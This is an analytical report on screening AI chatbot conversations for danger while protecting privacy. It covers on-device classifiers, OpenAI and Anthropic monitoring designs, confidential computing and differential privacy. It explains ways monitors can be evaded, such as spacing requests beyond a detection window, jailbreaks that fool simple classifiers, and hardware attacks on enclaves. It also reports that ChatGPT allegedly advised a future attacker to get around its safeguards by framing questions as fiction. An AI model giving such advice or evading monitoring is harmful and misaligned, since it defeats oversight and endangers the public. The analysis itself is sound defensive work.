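Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Menta*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find signs of depression, stress and suicidality in social media posts, and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in about 3 gigabytes of memory. It detected depression and stress more accurately than some models with 13 billion parameters, but the researchers do not highlight a similar advantage for suicide risk. People may also write differently to a counsellor than they do in public.

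*Beyond Scale* (2025) found that small general-purpose models were comparable to GPT-4 at this kind of task. One of its suicide-risk tests covered 100 people, 75 of whom were at risk, so a classifier that flagged everyone would have been right 75% of the time. The test gives little idea of how many harmless messages a phone would flag in the counselling app, where only about one message in 10,000 comes from someone in real danger. The app's operator would have to test any classifier on realistic counselling messages before relying on it.

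### Running a classifier on the app's own servers

Many safety classifiers are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Some are too large for a phone, but the app's operator could run them on its own servers. The messages would still leave the phone, but they would not go to a moderation company.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models. The operator writes a policy in plain language, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller version at 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active at a time. TechInformed reports that it fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. A small firm can rent such a GPU, but few phones have that much memory to spare.

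OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for developers with few examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that the models may be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

The counselling app could therefore run a small classifier on every message and gpt-oss-safeguard only on those it flags. The weaker classifier described earlier would flag 5,090 messages a day, or one every 17 seconds. If the larger model cleared most of the false flags, human reviewers would read far fewer private messages.

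Shieldstral, which may be small enough to run on a good phone, also takes instructions in plain language. An operator could ask it whether the writer intends to hurt herself, instead of whether the message mentions suicide. It scored 91.3 on a test of such fine distinctions, but an AI wrote the test examples.

Running its own classifier would also reduce the app's legal risk under California's wiretap law, because there would be no moderation company that a plaintiff could accuse of eavesdropping. But the operator could still read and store everything, so users would depend entirely on its promises and security.

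### Warning the user and nobody else

With on-device screening, a phone can warn its user, remove personal details from a message before sending it, or report what it finds to a company. These designs have very different effects on privacy.

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos on a child's device for nudity, gore and violence. When it detects any, it blurs the picture, warns the child, suggests ways to get help and offers to message a trusted adult. Apple doesn't receive the picture or learn that the software flagged it. The feature is on by default for children, though a parent can turn it off. If the parent has set a passcode, the parent must enter it before a child under 13 can open the picture.

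Adults can turn on a similar feature, and Apple does not learn what it detects either. Google has built the same kind of screening into Android. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes a system service, introduced in November 2024, that blurs nude images in Google Messages and warns the user.

Apple's latest software also lets a child report someone who sends them nude pictures. The picture goes to Apple, which reviews it and may pass the report to the police. Nothing leaves the phone unless the child chooses to send it, so the counselling app could do the same for users who want a person to read their messages.

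### Removing names before the text leaves

A phone or laptop can also strip out personal details and send on the rest. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for this. It has 1.5 billion parameters, with 50 million active at a time, and can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords, and marks each one it finds. The surrounding software can then replace them with labels.

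On a large set of invented texts in several languages, the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it marked was correct. On invented medical consultations and legal questions, it found only 80%, and 41% of what it marked counted as correct. These scores were lower partly because the test counted only details about the person asking, while the filter also marked other people's. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the examples, both figures rose to 96%. The counselling app would probably need similar training, and someone would have to write or label the examples.

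Suppose 100,000 of the app's daily messages each contain one identifying detail. A filter that finds 98% of these details would miss 2,000 a day, and one that finds 80% would miss 20,000.

Some details are much harder to find than others. In another of OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 92% of phone numbers when the words just before them explained what they were, but only 41% of addresses. It also found fewer details in some languages, catching 96% in English and 72% in Turkish with the same kind of clue.

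Even if the filter made no mistakes, it would leave in details that could identify someone. If a user writes that Mark has been drinking since he lost his job at the fire station, the filter should hide "Mark", but it has no category for employers or occupations, so a neighbour could still recognise him. OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity and advises particular caution with medical text.

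Masking can also make the AI's answers worse. In OpenAI's published example, the filter replaces both the sender and the recipient of an email with "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" and hides a product's launch date. A counselling model might not be able to tell a user's husband from her brother. The app could fix this by numbering the labels, keeping the list of real names on the phone, and putting the names back when the reply arrives.

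Redaction does not detect danger, so the app would still need a safety classifier. The classifier should work fairly well on redacted text, because "I no longer see the point" is just as alarming without the user's name.

### Reporting matches to a company

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos for known child sexual abuse material as iPhones uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would do the hash matching itself and attach the encrypted result to each upload. Apple could read the results only if an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching photos and report confirmed cases.

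Security experts criticized the plan in October, and by mid-December Apple had removed all mention of it from its child-safety page, according to MacRumors' *Apple Child Safety Features*. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

The privacy argument for the plan was reasonable. Other companies check photos on their servers, where they can open any photo. Apple would have learned nothing about the photos of users who stayed below the threshold.

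Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, denied that running part of the scan on the phone made it a security feature. They argued that such scanning can fail, that people can evade it, and that governments or others can abuse it. A phone holds notes, messages and photos that the owner may never have meant to share, while a server holds only what people have uploaded. Once every phone contains a scanner, a government can demand that it look for something else, such as a banned political image. The owner can't easily check what the scanner is looking for, because a list of hashes does not show what the images are.

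Apple replied at the time that it would refuse such demands and that the scan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud. But both limits depended on Apple's policy, which a change of law or management could overturn. Much of the opposition to message scanning in the EU comes from similar fears.

The objection is much weaker against a phone that only warns its user. An update could still add reporting later, but outsiders can inspect software on a phone more easily than software on a company's server, and they could notice if it began sending reports. Researchers who studied SafetyCore, for example, extracted its model from a phone. The same access also helps attackers, and the researchers used the extracted model to make images that it misjudged.

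### Why some checks have to stay on the server

Users can disable a check that runs on their own phones. This is fine when the check exists for their benefit, and a user who finds helpline notices upsetting may have good reason to turn them off. But someone who wants help with a weapon can also modify the app, or bypass it and send requests directly to the server. An AI provider therefore can't rely on checks on the user's device to prevent misuse, and will want to keep its own on the server.

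Classifiers on phones also go out of date. A company can replace the classifier on its server for everyone at once, but a phone keeps the old one until it updates. Apple's detection of gore and violence, for instance, requires the latest version of its software. People with older or cheaper phones may not be able to run a new classifier, so they would get worse protection or have to send their messages to a server for screening.

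One compromise is to let the phone decide the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a larger classifier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested very simple classifiers, which look mainly at the words and letter patterns in a text, on attempts to get around an AI's safeguards. They did about as well as larger models on familiar kinds of attack, but they often classified unfamiliar kinds as harmless with high confidence, so those attacks would not have been sent to the larger classifier. The small language models in the table may do better, but an operator should test them for the same failure.

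A phone also has no access to other accounts, so it can't do cross-session detection that links requests from several of them. But it can keep a single user's history for months without giving anyone else a copy, and could detect, for example, that her messages have grown more desperate since a funeral.

### What could the counselling app move to the phone?

The check for suicide risk is the best candidate, as long as its main purpose is to show the user a helpline.

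| Check | Could it move? | What the app would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk, to show a helpline | Yes | Some accuracy, and quick updates |
| Removing names and addresses | Yes, on better phones | Some context for the AI's answers |
| Harmful replies from the AI | Yes, but with little benefit, since the server already has them | Control over what modified apps display |
| Suicide risk, to alert a reviewer | Only if the user agrees to send the text | Alerts about people who refuse or don't respond |
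| Known abuse images | Only by having the phone report its user | Users' trust that their phone does not inform on them |
| Misuse of the AI, and patterns across accounts | No | |

A weaker classifier may be good enough for the helpline, because false flags do much less harm when nobody else sees them. Suppose the phone's classifier finds only 80 of the 100 people in danger each day when it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. The operator could lower the threshold until the classifier found 90, even if that doubled the false flags to 10,000 a day. If people had to review the flagged messages, their reading would rise from 85 hours a day to about 168. With the flags kept on the phone, someone who sends 200 harmless messages would see about two unnecessary notices instead of one.

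The greatest loss would be the chance for a person to step in. If a user wrote that she had taken an overdose, the phone could display an emergency number and offer to send her last few messages to a counsellor, but she might refuse or already be unconscious. The operator could ask users in advance whether the app may send a message automatically in an emergency. Some would probably agree, but the app would then be reporting from the phone, and a false flag could expose a private conversation.

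The operator would also learn less about its mistakes. It could count how often the helpline notice appeared, without collecting any text, but the count would not show whether the classifier was missing people who write in Hindi. To find out, the operator would need test messages or volunteers willing to share their own messages.

Moving the suicide check to the phone reduces the number of companies that receive the user's messages only if the app was using one company for the scores and another for the answers. Even then, the app's operator and the provider of the answering model still receive every message. To keep conversations on the phone, the app would also have to run its answering model there, and a model small enough to run on a phone would probably be a worse counsellor. The alternative is to leave the model in the cloud and try to stop the people who run the servers from reading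 the messages.

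## Can a provider screen conversations that its staff cannot read?

A provider can screen conversations that its staff cannot read, at least for text, but its software still has to read them in every design fast enough for general use. A program can score a message, keep an encrypted copy and send the provider's staff only a label. How much privacy this gives depends on who controls the program, who holds the encryption keys and who investigates alerts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such designs for business customers that did not want a provider to store their conversations.

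Suppose the counselling app gets its AI's replies from one of these companies, so its million daily messages reach the company's servers in any case.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing adds temporary records to zero data retention (ZDR), and the customer stores them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's developer guide, describes how it works. A safety classifier selects exchanges (a prompt and its response) that need a closer look, and a sampling rule selects others. The system encrypts each exchange and writes it to the customer's own storage account at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records and their locations, but no copies of the records.

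Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find signs of misuse, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems.

The customer can also add its own encryption key. OpenAI's key alone then can't open a record, so the automated review works only while the customer lets it use the second key. If the customer withdraws that key, OpenAI could presumably respond by cutting off the customer's access to its models.

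The label's small size is itself a strong protection. With 13 categories and four levels of severity, each alert would be one of 52 possible labels, which is little more information than a single letter of the alphabet. OpenAI could learn from the label that one of the app's users had set off a serious alert, but the label would not include what she wrote.

The 30-day copies seem inconsistent with the name "zero data retention", and Convective warns customers that their own access controls and retention policies now have to cover them. If the classifier picked out 5,090 messages a day, as the app's weaker classifier does, and the sampling rule picked one in a thousand of the rest, the app's storage account would hold about 183,000 exchanges at any time. If the classifier looks for signs of self-harm, many of those exchanges would be about very painful moments in people's lives.

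This way of choosing exchanges may also weaken detection. The system is supposed to catch attackers whose requests each look harmless, but if the classifier does not flag a request, the system stores it only when the sampling rule picks it. If the rule picks one request in a thousand, the chance that it picks at least two of an attacker's twelve requests is about one in 15,000. The classifier therefore has to flag requests that look only slightly suspicious, so the system stores more text from innocent people.

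On 22 September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out the system to API customers in phases. Customers have to set up the storage and meet other technical and operational requirements.

OpenAI can also store the exchanges itself. In August, it said it was developing an option in which the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its developer documentation now lists Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off". Under this arrangement, OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero data retention (ZDR), and can then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs on servers it manages. The arrangement supports only three of OpenAI's endpoints.

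OpenAI's staff do not review these logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI would struggle to carry out a legally required review if nobody there could decrypt the logs, so this version may rely more on internal rules than on encryption. The documentation describes this version only briefly and does not mention customer-held keys. Customers would need to know who holds the keys before treating the two versions as equally private.

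In both versions, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for people to review.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, has three options that a customer can turn on separately. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypt the data with its own keys, and choose fully automated review, in which no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. A customer can therefore use the system without ruling out human review by Anthropic.

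With automated review, software scans a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Many of the more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted wanted this because strict rules govern who may see their legal or medical records, and their own staff already have clearance.

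Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. Suppose it is 30 days. In the earlier example, twelve suspicious requests from one account gave an 84% chance that it belonged to a misuser. An attacker who sent one every five days would never have more than about six in the window, so the probability would be only 0.7%. Keeping a running score after the text is deleted would prevent this.

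Anthropic seems to want the customer to keep all its traffic for the window, whereas OpenAI's system keeps only selected exchanges. For the counselling app, that could mean storing 30 million messages instead of 183,000. Software that can look back at everything is more likely to piece together an attack from harmless-looking requests. But a thief who got into the app's storage would also find far more messages, nearly all of them unrelated to cyberattacks.

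It isn't clear where the software reads the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describing the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which might mean that it runs in the customer's own account. But Wells Fargo's security chief said that the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic also warns customers that their cloud company will bill them for data that leaves their account (egress). This suggests that Anthropic's systems take out at least some of the text to examine it.

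As of late November 2026, Anthropic was still releasing the system in phases and aimed to make it broadly available later in the autumn, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Companies have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that submitting the form does not guarantee access.

### Hardware that shuts out the operator

Both systems control what happens to stored text, but the model still has to work on readable text while it answers, usually on a server that the provider's engineers control. An engineer with enough access could in principle copy a message at that moment.

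Confidential computing is meant to prevent staff from reading conversations. A processor sets aside part of the computer's memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip. It decrypts the data only while working on it. The people who run the machine can start and stop it, but if they look into the protected memory, they see only scrambled data.

The user's app needs to check that it is talking to such a machine and not to an ordinary server whose owner claims to be running one. This check is called remote attestation. Phala's *Private Inference*, a vendor's description of its own service, shows the usual steps. The app sends the server a new random number. The processor replies with a statement that contains the number and a hash of the software it is running, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, here Intel. Including the number stops a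 dishonest server from replaying an old statement. The app verifies the signature and checks that the hash belongs to a version of the software it accepts. If both checks pass, it sends the message over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. The signature would still be valid if the accepted version copied every message into a log. Someone independent has to read the code to check for this, which is easier when the code is public. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project with the open-source Tinfoil community to run companies' proprietary models in this way, with all the shared code published.

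Providers have good reason to keep their safety classifiers secret, because attackers could study a published one. A provider could instead publish only the code that decides what may leave the protected memory. Outsiders could then confirm that the classifier, however it works internally, can send out only a category and a severity.

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on protected hardware, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's system, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and deletes them after answering. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, and iPhones do not send data to servers running unpublished software. Meta's WhatsApp uses a similar system for AI features such as summaries of unread messages.

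Both systems send requests through another company's relay to hide the sender's identity from the servers. Otherwise, an operator who wanted one person's messages could direct only that person's requests to a server that had been tampered with. But a provider that can't tell which requests come from the same person can't do cross-session detection. OpenAI and Anthropic want to link requests, so they have to give up some of this protection or find another way to provide it.

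According to the same article, private AI clouds are weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users of a private cloud still have to trust the chipmaker, the network operators and whatever system monitors for abuse.

OpenAI introduced its version, Private Inference, at a developer event on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of business customers (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It is an early test version, and OpenAI has not announced a price or a general release date. Private Inference covers the text while the model answers, and Private Safety Processing covers the screening across exchanges. If both work as OpenAI describes, its staff could not read the text at any stage, except in the cases of flagged images and legal demands.

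The protection also has to cover the model's intermediate calculations, which can reveal much of the original text. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form on the machine for up to 24 hours, even under ZDR, to avoid repeating work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one.

Researchers have broken this kind of hardware several times. In 2025, academic teams showed that an attacker could place a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and recover secrets that the chip was supposed to protect. Some teams extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attacks require physical access to the server, and chip makers generally don't design these products to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable if the concern is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if it is the provider or the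 cloud company it rents from, since they have physical access to the servers.

Even so, an employee who wants to read a customer's messages would have to physically open a server in a guarded data centre instead of typing a command at a desk. Confidential computing therefore protects well against casual snooping, but less well against a provider that is determined to look or is forced to by its government.

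### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simplified example, a phone uses a server to add 3 and 5 without revealing either number. The phone picks two secret numbers, 40 and 70, and sends the server 43 and 75. The server adds them and returns 118. The phone subtracts 110, the sum of its secret numbers, and gets 8. Real systems can multiply as well as add, and a classifier consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle score a message it can't read.

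These systems are slow. In most of them, each encrypted number contains a little random error, which grows with every calculation. The server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the error before it spoils the answer. Steps other than addition and multiplication need approximations, which add more work.

In 2024, a research system called THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on an encrypted text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. GLiGuard, a somewhat larger safety classifier, checks a short unencrypted text in 26 milliseconds, about 23,000 times as fast. To screen a million messages a day at THOR's speed, the counselling app would need about 7,000 processors running around the clock. Researchers have since found faster methods, but even with a hundredfold improvement the app would need 70 processors, while one is enough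 for readable text. Confidential computing usually slows a model by only a few per cent.

Homomorphic encryption is already practical for much smaller jobs. For example, Apple uses it to let an iPhone check an incoming caller's number against a company's database without revealing the number.

Besides being slow, the calculation produces an encrypted result that only the user's phone has the key to. That suits a check for suicide risk, since the phone can decrypt the score and show a helpline number. This would protect the user's privacy about as well as screening on the phone, and the app's developer wouldn't have to fit the classifier onto the phone or reveal it to users. But it doesn't help a provider that is looking for misuse, because the provider can't read the score and an attacker is unlikely to report it.

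### Summaries of many conversations

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it built to learn how people use its AI without having staff read their conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a further automated check looks for private information in the descriptions. Anthropic's analysts see only the remaining titles and descriptions, such as "help with sleeping after a bereavement", and how common each group is.

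Such summaries could be very useful to the counselling app. If thousands of flagged messages were grouped under funeral planning, the operator would learn, without anyone reading them, that its classifier was mistaking grief for danger.

Clio's protections are sensible rules, but they do not mathematically guarantee privacy. Suppose Clio discarded every group with fewer than ten accounts. Someone who knew that a particular user had a rare illness could open nine accounts and write similar messages from each. The group would then have ten accounts, and its description might include a detail that only the real patient had mentioned.

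Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It applies to any program M that turns people's data into published results. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's conversations, and any set S of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's conversations can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

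The usual way to do this is to add random noise. If the counselling app wants to publish how many of its users mentioned suicide this week, and each user counts once, it can add a random number with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about 10. An error that size hardly matters if the true count is 5,000, but it hides whether the true count is 0 or 1.

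In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, a differentially private system similar to Clio. It adds noise when it groups conversations, and it describes each group using keywords that it also selects privately. The description therefore can't depend much on any one person, even if someone has planted nine other accounts in the same group. Urania's descriptions lose some detail, especially about unusual topics.

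The guarantee also makes these systems useless for finding one dangerous user. In the earlier example, one account in 100,000 belonged to a misuser. With an ε of 1, that account's own conversations could raise the odds that it belonged to a misuser by a factor of at most 2.7, leaving them below three in 100,000. Seeing twelve suspicious requests directly raised those odds by a factor of 531,441. Any statistic that could identify the misuser could also identify a grieving user.

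Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own. To remove the accounts, Anthropic had to trace Clio's findings back to each of them. This link is useful for investigations, but analysts at a company that keeps it can no longer claim that they see only anonymous summaries.

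### How the designs compare

| Design | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Where it is readable | What the provider's staff see | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | The business customer, for selected exchanges | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds its own key | OpenAI's servers, and wherever the review runs | Category and severity | OpenAI's software and the customer |
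| Private Retention | OpenAI | Possibly OpenAI | OpenAI's servers | Category and severity; text if the law requires | OpenAI's software, staff and rules |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The business customer | The customer | Anthropic's servers, and wherever the review runs | No text; flags go to the customer | Anthropic's software and the customer |
| Private Inference | Nobody, unless another system does | The protected hardware | Inside the protected hardware | Nothing while the model runs | The chip maker and whoever checks the software |
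| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody needs to | The user | The user's device | Nothing, not even the score | The encryption method and the user's own device |
| Clio | The provider | The provider | The provider's servers | Descriptions of groups | The provider |

The two commercial monitoring systems prevent only the provider's staff from reading the text. The counselling app's operator can still read everything, and its employees may look at more of it than before because they now receive the alerts. These systems offer some benefit to a user who worries that OpenAI's contractors might see her messages, but a user who worries about a small start-up's employees gains nothing and may be worse off.

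Storing text with the customer also changes whom a court would order to produce it. When the New York Times obtained ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had never kept theirs. Under the new systems, those customers will hold up to 30 days of records themselves, which someone suing them could demand. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain these records in a lawsuit against the AI company. American courts can order a party to produce documents that it controls, even if someone else holds them. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI controls the records because it has indexed them and the customer may not delete them. OpenAI could answer that it can't open them without the customer's key.

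### When the customer is the suspect

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is an outsider. If a thief uses an API key stolen from a bank, the bank will want to know, and its security team can probably tell the thief's requests from its engineers' better than the provider can.

Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is the culprit, or if the thief has also taken over the account that receives the alerts. Suppose a company set up a fake counselling app to collect secrets for blackmail and used an AI model to write the threats. The company's staff would read the alert and learn which of their requests to reword.

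OpenAI has a partial answer, because it receives the category and severity as well and can use them to decide whether to act. It can also turn to Safety Retention, though this requires written notice, which would warn the wrongdoer. Anthropic says that the flags go "directly to the customer", whose staff then take over. It doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic could reasonably require some customers to report back on serious alerts, or count how many they leave unanswered.

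Acting on a label alone would also harm innocent customers. In the earlier example, 100 security testers sent the same kinds of requests as one attacker. If OpenAI suspended every account with a severe cyber alert, it would cut off 100 legitimate businesses to stop one criminal. Its reviewers could often tell the attacker from the testers by reading the text, but under this design they have to rely on what the customer tells them.

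Eligibility checks reduce the risk somewhat. Both companies offer these systems only to customers they have approved, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. The design therefore suits banks better than new, unknown firms, which is probably one reason such firms would find it harder to get access.

### Appeals and audits without the text

If OpenAI restricts a customer because of an alert, the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. The customer decides whether to share them, but doing so gives up some of its users' privacy. If the counselling app faced suspension because of one user's messages, it would have a strong reason to hand them over, and the user would have no say.

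A dishonest customer could edit a conversation before sending it to the provider. A fairly simple remedy is for the provider to keep a hash of each encrypted record in its index. The hash would reveal nothing about the text, but the provider could later compare it with the hash of the record the customer produces to see whether anyone had changed the record.

The customer also has to investigate. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who says that under OpenAI's approach the vendor holds the alert, but ZDR moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer. A large bank has a security team for this, but the counselling app may have three engineers and no one on duty at night, so an alert about a stolen key could sit unread until Monday.

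Gogia also thinks these systems are feasible to build and that verification is the difficult part. A provider that can't read flagged text can't easily measure how often its flags are wrong. It would have to ask customers, and some won't answer, while others will call every flag a mistake. It could also test the system with invented attacks, or pay customers to review a random sample of alerts and return only the totals. Without such checks, the false-positive rate could rise for months before anyone at the provider noticed.

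When a provider learns that a classifier missed something, it can recheck the stored records without human readers by running a better classifier over them, much as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would suit this best if it keeps the whole window of traffic, since Private Safety Processing will already have discarded most exchanges.

Customers need evidence as well, because they can't see inside the provider's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for not explaining how their software would read data that their staff supposedly couldn't see, and for not publishing an independent audit. OpenAI has since released its white paper and developer guide, which answer some of the technical questions. But a description of the design is much weaker evidence than an outside test of whether the running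 system follows it.

An audit can also go out of date. If a provider updates its monitoring software every week, an audit from January is weak evidence about the version running in June, which might return a sentence of explanation instead of a label. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in a conference talk that privacy technology can improve safety as well as privacy (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*), but he lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Remote attestation could help with updates. If each new version had to appear in a public log before customers' systems would accept it, the provider could not make the software report more without leaving a public record of the change.

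### Who gets these protections?

Few people who confide in chatbots will benefit directly. Private Safety Processing is for approved business and API customers and does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web noted. The Private Inference trial is also limited to businesses, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. If the grieving user opened ChatGPT instead of the counselling app, the ordinary consumer rules would allow OpenAI's staff to read her conversation once a classifier flagged it.

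Apple and WhatsApp already offer confidential computing to ordinary users at no extra charge, so the hardware does not prevent companies from protecting consumers. Scale may be part of the reason others have not done the same. OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs for a wider release, and the employee leading the Private Inference project has described the trial as a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone", according to Faisal.

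A harder problem is that both monitoring systems rely on the customer to investigate alerts. A bank can ask its security team whether an engineer was authorised to scan a network, but when a consumer's account sets off an alert, the customer is also the suspect, and nobody else has a copy of the text. In a consumer version, either someone other than the user would have to review serious alerts, or the provider would have to act on the label alone. In suicide risk cases, the user is usually the person in danger, not a suspect, so the software could show her the alert and offer to connect her with someone who can help.

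## How should confidentiality be weighed against oversight?

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user whose conversations had broken its rules. A classifier had flagged the account and people had reviewed it, but OpenAI did not think the evidence was strong enough to report the user to the police. The following February, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This is a hard case for anyone who wants providers to keep conversations confidential.

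### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral, so the company only banned the account. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026), says that the system had flagged the user's conversations several times that month and that the company's leaders made the final decision. The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to act.

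On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). She then apparently killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

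No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had more than seven months to act, but they might have visited once and found no grounds to do anything more.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. Some of these changes apparently came before the attack. Her letter doesn't mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Doing so might have brought this one back to the company's attention.

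In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published an account of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT's answers were part of the failure. A model that refused such requests more reliably would reduce the danger without disclosing anyone's conversations.

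Canada's privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. The government's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would leave that choice with the company. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt herself or someone else, and direct her to a crisis service where she can reach a person. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

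The bill would also make companies publish "the criteria and processes, if any" for deciding when to notify the police, along with the number of notifications, according to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026). The words "if any" mean a company could comply by announcing that it never notifies the police. A later review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had almost finished hearing witnesses and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

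### Police, parents and trusted contacts

In 2025, OpenAI said that it might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private (OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*). Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported this policy a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company.

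OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a fuller procedure. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, and the most worrying cases are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It can also alert parents to a teenager's distress, but they can't read the conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system flags a conversation about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to seek help and warns that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they consider it serious, the contact receives a short alert without a transcript, according to AI Directory.

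Even a short alert reveals something very personal about the user to the contact. But the user chose the contact and can remove that person at any time, so she has far more control than she would over a police visit. The feature's main weakness is that it helps only people who set it up in advance. People with nobody to name get no protection from it, and they may be at particular risk.

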